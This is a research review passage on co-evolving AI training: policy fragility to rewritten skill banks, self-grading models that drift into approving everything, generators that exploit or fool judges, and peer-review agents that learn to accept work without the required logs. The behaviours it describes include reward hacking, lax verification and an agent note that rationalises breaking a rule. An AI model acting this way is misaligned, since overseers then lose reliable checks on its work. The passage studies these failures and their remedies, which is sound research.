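Feng and colleagues studied four methods on five benchmarks, in six settings. The methods were SkillRL, ReSkill, Evolving-RL and ARISE, which learns strategies for mathematics problems. The policies had about 4 or 7 billion parameters, and each setting used a single training run.

GPT-4o wrote three versions of each delivered bank. One reworded the skills without changing their meaning, one deleted steps or added irrelevant material, and one replaced the strategies with wrong ones. Retrieval ran once, on the original bank, so the policy received the same skills in each condition and only their text differed. Proposition 1 doesn't cover two further tests, one that changed which skills the bank contained and one that removed the bank.

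To see how fragility develops, Feng and colleagues tested policy checkpoints from throughout a training run, using the same delivered bank and the same rewrites for each. The resulting *fragility curve* shows how much success each checkpoint loses under the rewrites. In SkillRL on ALFWorld, the initial policy succeeded 5.2% of the time with the delivered bank, 12.1% with misleading skills and 21.7% with no bank, so the bank lowered its success rate. At step 90, the figures were 88.8%, 77.1% and 73.3%.

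Fragility grew in every setting except SkillRL on WebShop, five of the six. The criterion was lenient, since a setting counted if the loss grew significantly for any one of the three kinds of rewrite. Still, the loss grew significantly in 12 of the 18 combinations of setting and rewrite, far more than chance would produce.

Some of this growth is expected when learning succeeds, because wrong advice hurts performance only if the policy follows advice. Rewording the skills is a more informative test because the advice stays the same. The loss from rewording grew significantly in four settings.

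Performance with reworded skills also improved over training, unlike in the small mathematical model. In SkillRL on ALFWorld, it rose from 5.7% to 77.6%. The policy gained a lot of ability that didn't depend on the skills' exact wording, along with some that did.

### How much the delivered pairs lose

The table gives success rates for the final policies. Mind2Web tests web navigation, ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, and AMC23 is a set of competition mathematics problems. The last column is the largest loss from rewriting divided by the gain from using the delivered bank instead of no bank.

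| Setting | Delivered bank | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No bank | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 88.8% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 71% |
| SkillRL, WebShop | 52.4% | 51.5% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 45.9% | 77% |
| ReSkill, ScienceWorld | 50.3% | 39.4% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 34.2% | 68% |
| ReSkill, ALFWorld | 76.9% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 93% |
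| Evolving-RL, Mind2Web | 25.2% | 23.2% | 20.3% | 20.4% | 15.8% | 52% |
| ARISE, AMC23 | 87.4% | 82.5% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 75.3% | 54% |

Worst-case success was 5 to 13 points below the peak, a drop that erased 52% to 93% of the bank's gain. No rewrite improved success by more than evaluation noise in any of the 18 combinations, as Proposition 1 predicts. The combinations come from six policies, so they are not 18 independent confirmations.

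They also don't show that the acceptance rule is the cause. GRPO trained each policy with skills from its own bank in the prompt, and a model may do best with text like the text it trained on, even if that text wasn't selected for it. The fragility curve can't separate these explanations because it holds the bank fixed and varies only the policy. A direct test would be to train one policy with a fixed bank and another with a bank that the acceptance rule revises, then compare how much performance each loses from rewording. Feng and colleagues report no such comparison.

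On ScienceWorld, ReSkill lost 10.9 points when its skills were reworded but only 2.6 when it was given misleading skills. Its bank has just seven skills, and the test used one rewording of them, so one or two unlucky phrases could account for much of the loss. Results also varied widely between checkpoints. Rewording cut success from 36.4% to 2.7% at step 240, but only from 49.0% to 47.0% at step 180. The step-180 policy was almost as good as the final one with the delivered bank and much better with the reworded one. This resembles the situation behind Proposition 2, where similar peaks differ in fragility, and it suggests that developers could get a sturdier policy just by testing rewrites before choosing a checkpoint.

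A loss from rewording would mean little if GPT-4o had changed the advice. Feng and colleagues had two judge models check all 190 reworded skills in the SkillRL and ReSkill settings, without telling them which version was the original. Both judged every pair equivalent, and both rejected all 40 pairs in which the meaning had been deliberately changed. One judge was GPT-4o, but the other came from a different company, and a person who rechecked half of the reworded skills agreed with the judges. The Evolving-RL and ARISE rewrites had no such check.

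### Over-specialisation with an honest grader

The scores in this study measure real success. The ALFWorld agent has put the right object in the right place, and the mathematics agent has found the right answer. Even with the worst rewrite of the bank, each policy did better than with no bank. The pairs are therefore over-specialised rather than joint exploits, and a user who never changed the bank would get their full benefit.

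For one kind of scaffold, the study confirms SIA's warning about fragility. SIA also warns of a misleadingly high score on the training grader. The study provides no evidence for that, because changing the bank is a swap test, which an honest pair can also fail.

The skills look better when the policy is swapped instead. Fan and colleagues gave the skills from Evolving-RL to an untrained model, and its success on ALFWorld rose from 45.5% to 60.4%. With the same skills, a model trained without any improved from 79.9% to 88.8%. Irrelevant skills neither helped nor harmed the Evolving-RL policy. The skills are probably not a private code between writer and solver, because they help other models this much. As with other scaffolds, the text transfers better than the policy trained to use it.

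It is less clear whether learning with a bank weakens the policy itself. Feng and colleagues trained a policy on ALFWorld without any skills, and its last five checkpoints solved an average of 70.6% of tasks. The SkillRL policy solved only 57.6% when they took its bank away, though the two tests used different numbers of tasks and different versions of the simulator. Fan and colleagues found instead that their Evolving-RL policy still solved 93.1% of tasks after its skills were removed, compared with 79.9% for a policy trained without any. This may be because Evolving-RL keeps generating new skills of varying quality, which makes it harder for the solver to rely on any particular text.

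### The CODA audit

Feng and colleagues turned their tests into an audit called CODA (Co-evolution Drift Audit). It needs only the delivered policy and bank, and first requires that the policy perform better with the bank than with no skills. This stops a policy from passing by ignoring its bank. It also discourages developers from supplying a bank so vague that rewriting can't damage it, because such a bank would probably not help the policy.

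The audit then measures how many tasks keep the same outcome after rewording. The success rate can hide changes in individual outcomes, because it stays the same if three tasks turn from success to failure and three others turn from failure to success. Across the six settings, rewording changed the outcome of 13% to 23% of tasks, while repeating the test with the original bank changed 6% to 8%. All six pairs failed the audit on this measure but passed its other criterion, that success with incomplete or misleading skills must not fall below success with no bank. CODA also reports the worst-case success rate.

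Developers are not allowed to write the rewrites used to test their own system. CODA supplies a fixed rewriting model and instructions, and publishes the resulting banks. A developer who controlled the rewriting could choose mild edits, or phrasings that resemble the training text, and report a small loss that doesn't reflect what later editors will do. An outside rewriter provides variation that neither the policy nor the bank has shaped.

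This independence may not last, because the suite is public. A developer could generate many rewrites with GPT-4o and the same instructions, then train on them. The policy might learn to read skills for their meaning, which would be a real improvement, or it might learn only GPT-4o's habits of paraphrase, in which case it would pass CODA but still fail when a person edited the bank. Testing it on fresh rewrites by people and other models would help distinguish these cases.

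### Reversing the selection rule

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues consider a system that keeps whichever candidate bank gives the current policy its *lowest* success rate. If the candidates again include every rewrite, no rewrite can lower success further, so fragility at that bank is zero. The proof is the same as for Proposition 1, with the sign changed. Any training that then improves the policy with this bank raises the policy's worst-case success.

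A policy with zero fragility at the worst bank can still be fragile at a good one. For example, a policy that scores 50% with the worst bank and 80% with the best has a fragility of 30 points when deployed with the best.

The policy may also stop using its skills. The worst candidate may contain bad advice, and the easiest defence is to ignore all advice. Fan and colleagues saw something like this when they trained the solver but not the skill writer, which left many skills unreliable. On new types of task, the policy solved 70.3% without skills and 69.7% with them. Restricting the adversary to rewordings that preserve meaning would avoid rewarding the policy for ignoring advice, since the advice would remain worth following.

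### Training with many banks

Proposition 2 suggests a different remedy: training the policy on a range of rewritten banks to maximise its average success. In the small mathematical model, this makes the classifier rely less on wording. Its accuracy on the original text falls slightly, but rewording the text reduces accuracy by less than before. Feng and colleagues leave testing this remedy experimentally to future work.

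ReSkill already varies the bank to some extent by mixing attempts with old and new versions. He and colleagues argue that this teaches the policy to work with new skills. As evidence, they froze a policy trained on ALFWorld and let the system write skills for ScienceWorld, where performance improved quickly. Yet the two ReSkill pairs had the largest losses in the CODA audit.

The two findings are compatible. In the ScienceWorld experiment, the system tested new skills on the frozen policy and kept those that helped. In the audit, nobody tested the rewrites before using them. A policy may benefit from new skills that a system selects for it but do worse after edits that weren't tested with it. Developers who revise a deployed bank could avoid some losses by testing each revision with the current policy before releasing it.

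The closest direct evidence about varied training comes from varying whole scaffolds. Bai and colleagues compared a 30-billion-parameter model trained in one scaffold with the same model trained in 18. On tasks in the original scaffold, success was 0.19 points lower with varied training (59.63% compared with 59.82%). It was 10.48 points higher in unseen combinations of scaffold components and 3.60 points higher in Claude Code. The small mathematical model predicts some loss at the peak, but here the loss was negligible.

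The choice of scaffolds also mattered. Bai and colleagues divided the scaffold into five components, such as the system prompt and the tool interface, and made three versions of each, giving 243 combinations. They chose 18 in which every pair of versions from two different components appeared equally often. With a smaller model and the same training budget, training on these gave better results than training on 18 random combinations or on all 243. A skill bank could similarly vary, for instance in its wording, level of detail and order of steps.

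Other results suggest that more varied training reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training a model in one scaffold improved its results by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two scaffolds it had never used. Training in all three improved those results by 9.5 and 20.3 points, but the model was then being tested in scaffolds it had trained in. *Orchard* (2026) reports a coding model trained with several scaffolds and teacher models. Its success rate ranged from 45.0% to 64.3% across three scaffolds, with a substantial drop in the one absent from its training data.

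None of these scaffolds learned along with the model. A skill bank keeps changing during training, so the system would have to generate new variants as the bank changes. Rewriting text takes little compute compared with running an agent through a task, but each variant still uses up attempts.

*SkillCycle* (2026) avoids the dependence in another way. During training, a copy of the model with access to the skills scores the answers of a copy without access, and the second copy learns from those scores and from the environment. The final policy works without any skills in its prompt, so later edits to the bank don't affect it until the next round of training.

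## One model that writes answers and grades them

When one language model both writes answers and grades them, the two roles use the same weights, so an update intended to improve the answers can also change the grading. A skill bank and its policy, by contrast, are separate, so a tester can rewrite one without changing the other.

Developers use this design because many tasks have no unit tests or answer key, and running a separate judge model makes training more expensive. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a released model that served as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. Training improved its judging and answering together, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

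### Rewards from a checklist

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied self-grading on tasks where a program can check whether a response is correct. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, to follow instructions with several explicit requirements. Before training, the larger model DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. A *verifier* answered these questions one at a time for each response, and the reward was the fraction it answered yes.

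Suppose a response must have three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". If the reward is the average over these requirements, a response that meets two of them gets 2/3, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it 0. Averaging separates near misses from complete failures, though it also rewards incomplete work. It reduces the effect of random errors too, because the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K) if the verifier's errors on K questions are independent. Averaging does not correct for a verifier that is consistently too lenient.

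Dash and colleagues measured task quality with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly. Command R7B scored 73.89% before training.

### Two ways to raise the score

When a model grades its own responses, training can raise the reward by loosening the grading as well as by changing the responses. If the verifier is separate and fixed, training can raise the reward only by changing the responses.

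Suppose a share *q* of answers are good, and the verifier approves every good answer and a share *b* of the bad ones. The expected reward is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*. With *q* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, this is 0.68. Raising *b* to 0.5 increases the reward to 0.80 without improving the answers. If *b* stayed at 0.2, *q* would have to rise to 0.75 to produce the same reward.

Loosening the verifier also reduces the incentive to improve the answers. A good answer earns 1 − *b* more than a bad one on average, so the difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5 in the example, and to zero if the verifier approves everything. The incentive to loosen is proportional to 1 − *q*, so a model that already answers well gains less by loosening.

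The same split appears in the gradient of the average reward. Let θ be the shared weights, π(*y*; θ) the probability of writing answer *y*, and R(*y*; θ) the verifier's score for it. Then

∇J(θ) = average of R(*y*; θ) ∇log π(*y*; θ) + average of ∇R(*y*; θ)

where both averages are over the model's own answers. The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second raises the scores of answers that the model already writes, and it is zero for a separate verifier. Dash and colleagues call this problem gradient coupling. They add that a self-grader has the same biases as the writer, so it may be most overconfident about exactly the responses that the writer finds easiest to produce.

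Sharing weights couples two systems more tightly than sharing a reward. A developer can freeze a scaffold while training the model inside it, but freezing a self-grader means keeping an old copy of the model, which becomes less like the model writing the answers as training continues.

### Approving everything

Dash and colleagues first trained the model on its own verdicts without safeguards. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the measured reward improved. They call this failure *always-yes collapse*, in which the verifier outputs "yes" for almost every question about every response.

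The verifier approving every response can't fully explain the fall. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so if all of them get full marks, training has nothing to reinforce and the model should change little. A drop of almost 19 points suggests the damage came earlier, while the verifier still gave different scores but ranked some bad responses too high. Alternatively, training the model to approve responses may have damaged its writing through the shared weights. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

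### Four safeguards

The simplest safeguard in Soft-SVeRL is repeated voting. The model answers each checklist question several times, and a requirement counts as met only if at least three quarters of the votes are yes. With three votes, all three must be yes. Voting reduces random error but does little about consistent leniency. A verifier that approves an unmet requirement 95% of the time still approves it unanimously in 86% of three-vote rounds.

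Dash and colleagues also trained the model as a verifier on labelled examples. Each example contains a prompt, a response, a checklist question and the correct verdict, and the model earns a reward for matching the verdict. This is the only one of the four safeguards that is an anchor, because the model cannot change the labels.

Replay adds the model's current responses to this verifier training, so that the training covers the kind of writing the model now has to grade. The labels come from the model's own votes. A question becomes a positive example if at least 75% of its votes are yes and a negative one if at most 37.5% are, and the system leaves out the rest. Replay can therefore entrench any mistake on which the votes agree.

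The remaining safeguard penalises approvals of failed responses. If a response misses any requirement according to the votes, training lowers the yes rate on every question about that response that received at least one yes. This also penalises correct approvals. In the Paris example, if a response's only fault is the word "travel", training would still lower the yes rate on the question about its three bullet points. The penalty can resist a collapse, but it can't reverse one, because once the verifier approves everything, no response counts as failed and the penalty no longer applies.

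| Verifier training | Votes per question | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples, penalty weight 0.5 | 3 | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, penalty weight 0.1 | 3 | 75.56% |
| Labelled examples and replay | 3 | 76.27% |
| Labelled examples and replay | 8 | 77.02% |

The score rose slightly with each change, and the full recipe finished 3.1 points above the starting model. The steps between rows are all under one point, measured on 541 prompts with the best run from a sweep of learning rates, so chance could explain any one of them. The comparison also has no run without labelled examples or without the penalty, so it does not show which safeguard prevents the collapse.

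The length of training matters more, because these runs lasted only 100 steps, while the unprotected run lost 19 points over 400. The results show that a protected self-grader can improve for a while, but not that it stays stable for 400 steps.

### Keeping the verifier fixed

Dash and colleagues also tried verifiers that stayed fixed during training. With a frozen copy of the initial model as verifier, the model's IFEval score was 73.83% at step 200, almost the same as at the start. Freezing the verifier prevented the collapse, but the model learned nothing useful from the frozen copy's grades.

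Stronger outside verifiers led to much higher scores. With OpenAI's open-weight models of 20 and 120 billion parameters as verifiers, IFEval scores reached 82.41% and 84.00% at step 200, and 84.20% and 85.00% at step 500. Training on the exact rules reached 88.92% at step 500. The self-grader's 77.02% comes from a much shorter run, so the gap of 7 to 8 points between it and the outside verifiers at step 500 may be larger or smaller than the drop caused by self-grading.

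The self-grader learned from labelled examples that the frozen copy never saw, so its advantage may come from those labels rather than from letting the verifier keep learning. A fairer test would train a copy on the same labels, freeze it and use it as the verifier.

The outside verifiers approved 28% and 29% of the requirements that the initial model's responses had failed to meet. Training still worked well, as expected from the invented example, because a steady *b* of 0.28 still gives good answers considerably more reward than bad ones. Leniency is less of a problem when it is known and constant than when it grows during training.

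A generator can still exploit a fixed verifier by finding its existing errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems against frozen judges that saw no reference answers. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of a small model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

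### More convincing wrong answers

A self-grader's approval rate could therefore rise because its grading became looser or because its answers got better at exploiting the original grading. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used a swap test to distinguish the two causes. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each mathematics problem and judged them, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had approved over those it had rejected. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy, measured against correct answers it never saw, stayed at about 20%.

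Zhou then had a frozen copy of the original model judge the wrong answers from before and after training. It approved 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Since the frozen copy had not changed, the answers themselves had become more convincing. Approval of wrong answers also rose with judges from other developers, from 48% to 57% with a Llama model and from 76% to 92% with a Gemma model. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the approval rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points.

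Swapping in a copy of the model from before training to grade the answers can reveal that the model's grading has become more lenient, but this test misses answers that exploit errors both versions make.

The huge gap between approval and accuracy depended on Zhou keeping accuracy artificially low by making the model answer without working through the problem. Approval can't exceed 100%, so the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which corresponds to 1 − *q* in the invented example. When the models could reason first, accuracy started at 76–88% and the gap was 9 to 13 points.

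Zhou's remedy was to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. When told only to recompute the solution, the judge still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. Writing its answer first cut this to 1.2%, even though the model was the same and could still see the candidate. If the judge's answer is independent of the candidate, the judge can approve a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, so it can't approve wrong candidates more often than it gets those problems wrong itself.

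Zhou also based the reward on a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. In the audits, this judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers, although accuracy stayed flat. The method separates the verdict from the candidate even though one model plays both roles, but it needs a judge that can solve the task and answers that can be matched exactly. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, far more than the writer could under its handicap. In ordinary self-grading, the two roles would share more mistakes. When a weak judge of computer programs committed to its own answer first, the gap got slightly worse.

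### A self-grader that stayed accurate

Self-grading doesn't always go wrong. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Ye, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on medical conversations from HealthBench. The model graded its own answers with its current weights, using criteria that physicians had written for each conversation.

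GPT-4.1, which took no part in this training, scored the model's answers to a harder set of questions. The score rose from 0.147 to 0.500 when the model graded itself during training, and to 0.446 when a frozen copy graded it. The self-grader's agreement with physicians' judgments did not decline over training. The self-grader was lenient from the start, giving the original answers 0.288 where GPT-4.1 gave 0.147, but the model still improved.

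One likely reason is that physicians decided what the rubrics required of a good answer, and the model judged only whether each criterion was met. But DeepSeek-R1's fixed checklists gave Soft-SVeRL's self-grader similar guidance, so rubrics alone don't explain the difference. The way the model was updated may also matter. Ye and colleagues treated each grade as a fixed number and trained only the answers. This leaves out the second term of the gradient, so grading could change only as a side effect. Dash and colleagues, by contrast, say their failed run optimised both roles jointly on the verifier's reward. The two studies also used different tasks and model sizes, and neither tested this explanation.

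Ye and colleagues found that the answers also became longer and less clear. GPT-4.1 may share some of the self-grader's preferences, so evaluation by physicians would have been a stronger test of the improvement.

### Shared training when tests supply the truth

The obvious defence against a lenient self-grader is to stop its verdicts from setting the writer's reward. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming tasks. In its method, V1-PairRL, a single model writes programs and compares them in pairs, and unit tests determine both rewards. As generator, the model earns 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. As verifier, it scores each of two programs from 1 to 10, and the system rescales each score to a value *v* between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, the verifier's reward is the average of 1 − |*v* − *y*| over the two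 programs, except that a program contributes nothing if |*v* − *y*| is more than 0.2.

Approving every answer can't raise the generator's reward here, but Singh and colleagues describe two other ways the shared training can fail. They report no measurements of either.

In the first, which they call the safe bet collapse, the verifier gives every program a middling score such as 0.5. This happens without the 0.2 threshold, and they attribute it to middling scores never being very wrong. The formula supports this explanation only weakly. Suppose the verifier correctly estimates that a program has a 60% chance of being correct. Without the threshold, a score of 0.5 always earns a reward of 0.5, while a score of 1 earns 0.6 on average. That advantage shrinks to zero as the chance approaches 50%, so a verifier that can barely distinguish good programs from bad ones gains little by giving more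 extreme scores.

The threshold provides that push, because a score of 0.5 now earns nothing while a score of 1 still earns 0.6 on average. The drawback is that the verifier learns to give a score of 1 when its confidence is only 60%, so its scores can't be used as probabilities.

Singh and colleagues also trained a version whose verifier scores one program at a time. They report that without the threshold, the model's ability to *write* programs collapsed. The generator's reward came only from the tests, so the damage must have passed through the weights it shares with the verifier. Two roles that share weights can therefore still affect each other even when their rewards are separate.

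The other failure is the empty solution loop, in which the generator produces empty or trivially wrong programs that the verifier can easily reject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that genuine attempts at a hard problem pass 10% of the time and that the verifier earns 0.6 for judging them. The combined reward is 0.7. Empty programs never pass, but the verifier can judge them perfectly, so the combined reward is 1. This is a joint exploit because the total rises only if the generator writes obviously wrong programs and the verifier is rewarded for rejecting them.

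To close this route, V1-PairRL trains the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program, so a set of empty programs yields no verification reward. However, this rule makes indiscriminate approval more rewarding than it would be if training included pairs of incorrect programs. A verifier that approves both programs earns half the reward when one is correct and all of it when both are. The verifier also gets no training on pairs of incorrect programs, although they are common in use. If only one of 16 candidate programs is correct, 105 of the 120 pairs contain two incorrect programs. This gap in training should matter little for picking the best candidate, but more for deciding whether any candidate is good enough.

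Shared training helped when both protections were in place. Singh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, with eight outputs per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning used all eight for programs, while V1-PairRL used four for programs and four for verdicts. Despite practicing on half as many programs, V1-PairRL had higher single-attempt accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points on three programming benchmarks.

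When each model also chose the best of 16 programs, V1-PairRL beat the version that judged programs one at a time by 6.5 to 7.3 points. On one benchmark, it scored 53.9% and the other version scored 47.4%. Part of the difference may come from extra computation, since the pairwise verifier made 32 comparisons and the other verifier made 16 judgments.

In the ablation most relevant to decoupling, Singh and colleagues trained another model on the same two tasks, but its verifier practised on programs that the original model had written before training began. The generator's later habits therefore could not affect this material. The new model did worse on all three benchmarks, probably because its verifier had to judge programs unlike those it had practised on. Dash and colleagues' small gain from replay is consistent with this result. Cutting a verifier off from the generator's current programs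 removes one way for errors to spread, but it also leaves the verifier out of date.

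## Separately trained checkers that stop checking

If the checker has its own weights, an update to the writer can't directly loosen the grading. But if the checker gets more reward for approving work than for examining it, it will learn to approve, whether or not it shares weights with the writer.

### Approving work without evidence

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game, designed by Shi and colleagues earlier that year, in which two language-model agents review each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or extracting records, while the system logs its tool calls. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the peer's complete log. But an agent can send only about 1,000 characters, and a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000, so following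 the rule means rejecting every time.

This rule does not affect the score. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. Suppose the peer's work is correct with probability *p*. Without the log, accepting it earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*), so accepting scores higher whenever *p* is above 1/2. The agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting would earn about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3.

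The agents discover this without any change to their weights. After each episode, they receive feedback on their verdicts and write a private note that stays in their memory. When an agent follows the rule, the feedback usually marks its verdict as wrong. After such feedback, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and began to accept. When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, no agent broke the rule in the first episode, but after the sixth, both agents broke it in 97.5% of episodes.

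The formula implies that more reliable peers create a stronger incentive to stop checking. Differences between models must matter too, because task success doesn't reliably predict which models stop checking. On the same tasks, Gemma 4 31B solved 86.0% and both agents accepted in 14.0% of episodes, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 83.5% and both agents accepted in 85.0%.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

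One possible remedy is a larger penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with a further penalty λ for accepting incorrect work. Without the log, accepting earns *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ) on average and rejecting earns 1 − 2*p*. Accepting still pays better if

λ < (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*)

The penalty must therefore exceed about 11 when *p* is 0.87, 36 when it is 0.95 and 196 when it is 0.99. The required penalty grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, because the numerator approaches 2 while the denominator approaches 0. Harmful acceptances become rarer as the peer improves, so each one needs a larger penalty to outweigh the gains from routine approval.

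Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived. A program cuts the log into 50-character pieces and checks whether at least 99% of them appear word for word in the peer's messages. If they do, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If they don't, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even if the work was correct. Rejecting without the log is then better at every value of *p*. When the log can be sent, an agent can earn 1 by obtaining it and judging the work correctly, which is a better policy than rejecting everything.

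The same weights run both agents and solve the tasks, so Luo and colleagues also rewarded correct task answers. Training used 192 interactions of six episodes each. The agents still saw the original score and feedback, and the new reward affected only the weight updates. The table gives results for ten-episode interactions on task sequences kept out of training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
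|---|---|---|
| Both agents accept, log too long to send | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log, log too long to send | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that accept after the complete log arrives | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

A swap test shows that this change doesn't depend on a trained partner. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. Its untrained partner still did so in 69.0%, almost as often as with another untrained agent. Luo and colleagues call the original behaviour collusion, but the agents were exploiting the same score independently. Each verdict earns its points separately, so an agent gains points by approving unseen work even if its peer always rejects.

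Agents can also follow the rule without catching errors. When the log was too long to send, acceptances of incorrect work fell from 21 to 1 in 200 verdicts, but this was because the trained agents rejected almost everything, though 87% of the work was correct. When the log could be sent, the published totals imply that these acceptances fell only from 18 to 15 in 200. This may be because the reward checks whether the log arrived, but not whether the reviewer read it. Once the log arrives, accepting the work without reading the log earns an average reward of 2*p* − 1 out of a possible 1, or 0.74 when *p* is 0.87.

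### Checks that every answer passes

Rewarding agreement itself creates a more direct incentive for lax checking. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to solve science questions and to write procedures for checking the solutions, such as working backwards from the answer. A fixed external model with 235 billion parameters applies each procedure to each solution and returns pass or fail. Training starts with 4,000 labelled questions and continues on 18,000 or 30,000 unlabelled ones. On the unlabelled questions, a solution's reward is the share of checks it passes.

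Suppose the reward for writing checks were also the pass rate. If E(*s*, *v*) is 1 when solution *s* passes check *v* and 0 otherwise, the objective would be to

maximise the average of E(*s*, *v*) over solutions *s* and checks *v*

A check that tests only the answer's format reaches the maximum because every solution can pass it. The solver then has nothing to learn from, as in always-yes collapse.

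He and colleagues use this simplified objective to explain the danger, but their consensus reward is less crude. It treats solutions that pass at least 80% of the checks as correct. A check that passes all of these solutions earns a reward equal to the share of the other solutions it rejects. If it fails any of them, it loses that amount. A format check that passes everything therefore earns 0, not the maximum, but it can still be the safer choice. Suppose a demanding check has probability *q* of passing all the solutions treated as correct, and rejects the same share of the others either way. Its average reward is 2*q* − 1 times that share, which is negative when *q* is below 1/2.

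To discourage trivial checks, He and colleagues add two geometric rewards, one for reliability and one for diversity. An embedding model turns each check into a vector, and the system averages the vectors for each question. If *d* is a check's distance from that average and *d*max is the largest such distance, the check's reliability reward is 1 − *d*/*d*max, which favours typical checks over irrelevant ones. The system then projects the vectors onto a plane and measures each check's direction θ from the average. The check's diversity reward is the average of 1 − cos(θ − θ′) over the other checks' directions θ′. The total reward is the consensus reward plus half of each geometric reward.

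Neither geometric term measures whether a check can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so checks of format, length and spelling could point in three different directions and all be useless for that purpose. The table shows accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, with 18,000 questions in the unlabelled stage.

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | UGPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.62% | 63.19% | 31.76% |
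| Unlabelled questions only, consensus reward | 58.08% | 63.00% | 31.61% |
| Labelled questions only | 62.63% | 63.27% | 32.03% |
| Labelled, then unlabelled with consensus reward | 63.13% | 63.27% | 32.07% |
| Labelled, then unlabelled with geometric reward | 64.14% | 63.53% | 32.46% |

When He and colleagues trained with the consensus reward alone, the checks formed tight clusters of similar, simple procedures. Accuracy stayed about where the labelled stage had left it, which suggests that the solver had stopped receiving useful rewards, not that it was learning to write worse answers. The geometric reward raised accuracy by 0.26 to 1.01 points, and the largest gain equals two of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions. Omitting the labelled questions, which serve as an anchor, had a larger effect on that benchmark and left the model below its starting accuracy on all three benchmarks.

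### When errors become rare

Checking can also lapse because it costs the checker something. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this as an inspection problem, using ideas from the economics of law enforcement. A solver gives a good answer with probability *g*, and a separate auditor inspects it with probability *a*. The auditor gains *C* for catching a bad answer, loses *F* for challenging a good one and pays *K* for each inspection. Inspecting is worthwhile if (1 − *g*)*C* − *gF* − *K* is positive, or equivalently if

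*g* < (*C* − *K*)/(*C* + *F*)

The solver gains Ω from giving a bad answer, perhaps because earlier training rewarded answers that merely sounded plausible, and loses *D* if the auditor inspects it. The solver therefore does better by giving good answers when *aD* is greater than Ω.

With the invented values *C* = 1, *F* = 0, *K* = 0.1, Ω = 0.3 and *D* = 1, inspection is worthwhile only while fewer than 90% of answers are good. If the solver does better than that, the auditor gains by stopping. Bad answers then become profitable again, and the solver gets worse until inspection is worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, with the solver giving good answers 90% of the time and the auditor inspecting 30% of all answers.

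A heavier penalty on the solver doesn't improve the answers at this equilibrium. Doubling *D* halves the inspection rate to 15%, but 90% of answers are still good, because *g* depends only on the auditor's payoffs. To raise *g* to 95%, the designer would have to double the reward for a catch or halve the cost of inspection. Learners may also circle this equilibrium without settling there, as in naive self-play.

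Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver and an auditor as separate learners on programming problems. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, but each had its own trained adapter. The solver either wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor either wrote one test intended to expose a bug or abstained. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46 of 80.

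Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs becoming common. Their held-out results fit that explanation poorly, because 59.8% of the solver's outputs were still wrong programs at the end of training. The reward scheme may be the cause instead. The auditor gained 1 for exposing a bug but lost 1 for a false alarm, 0.15 for a test that missed a bug and 2 for an invalid test. It lost nothing for abstaining, even when the program was wrong, so an auditor that was bad at writing tests would do best by writing none. The run shows that a checker with its own weights can stop checking, but it doesn't show that rare errors were the reason.

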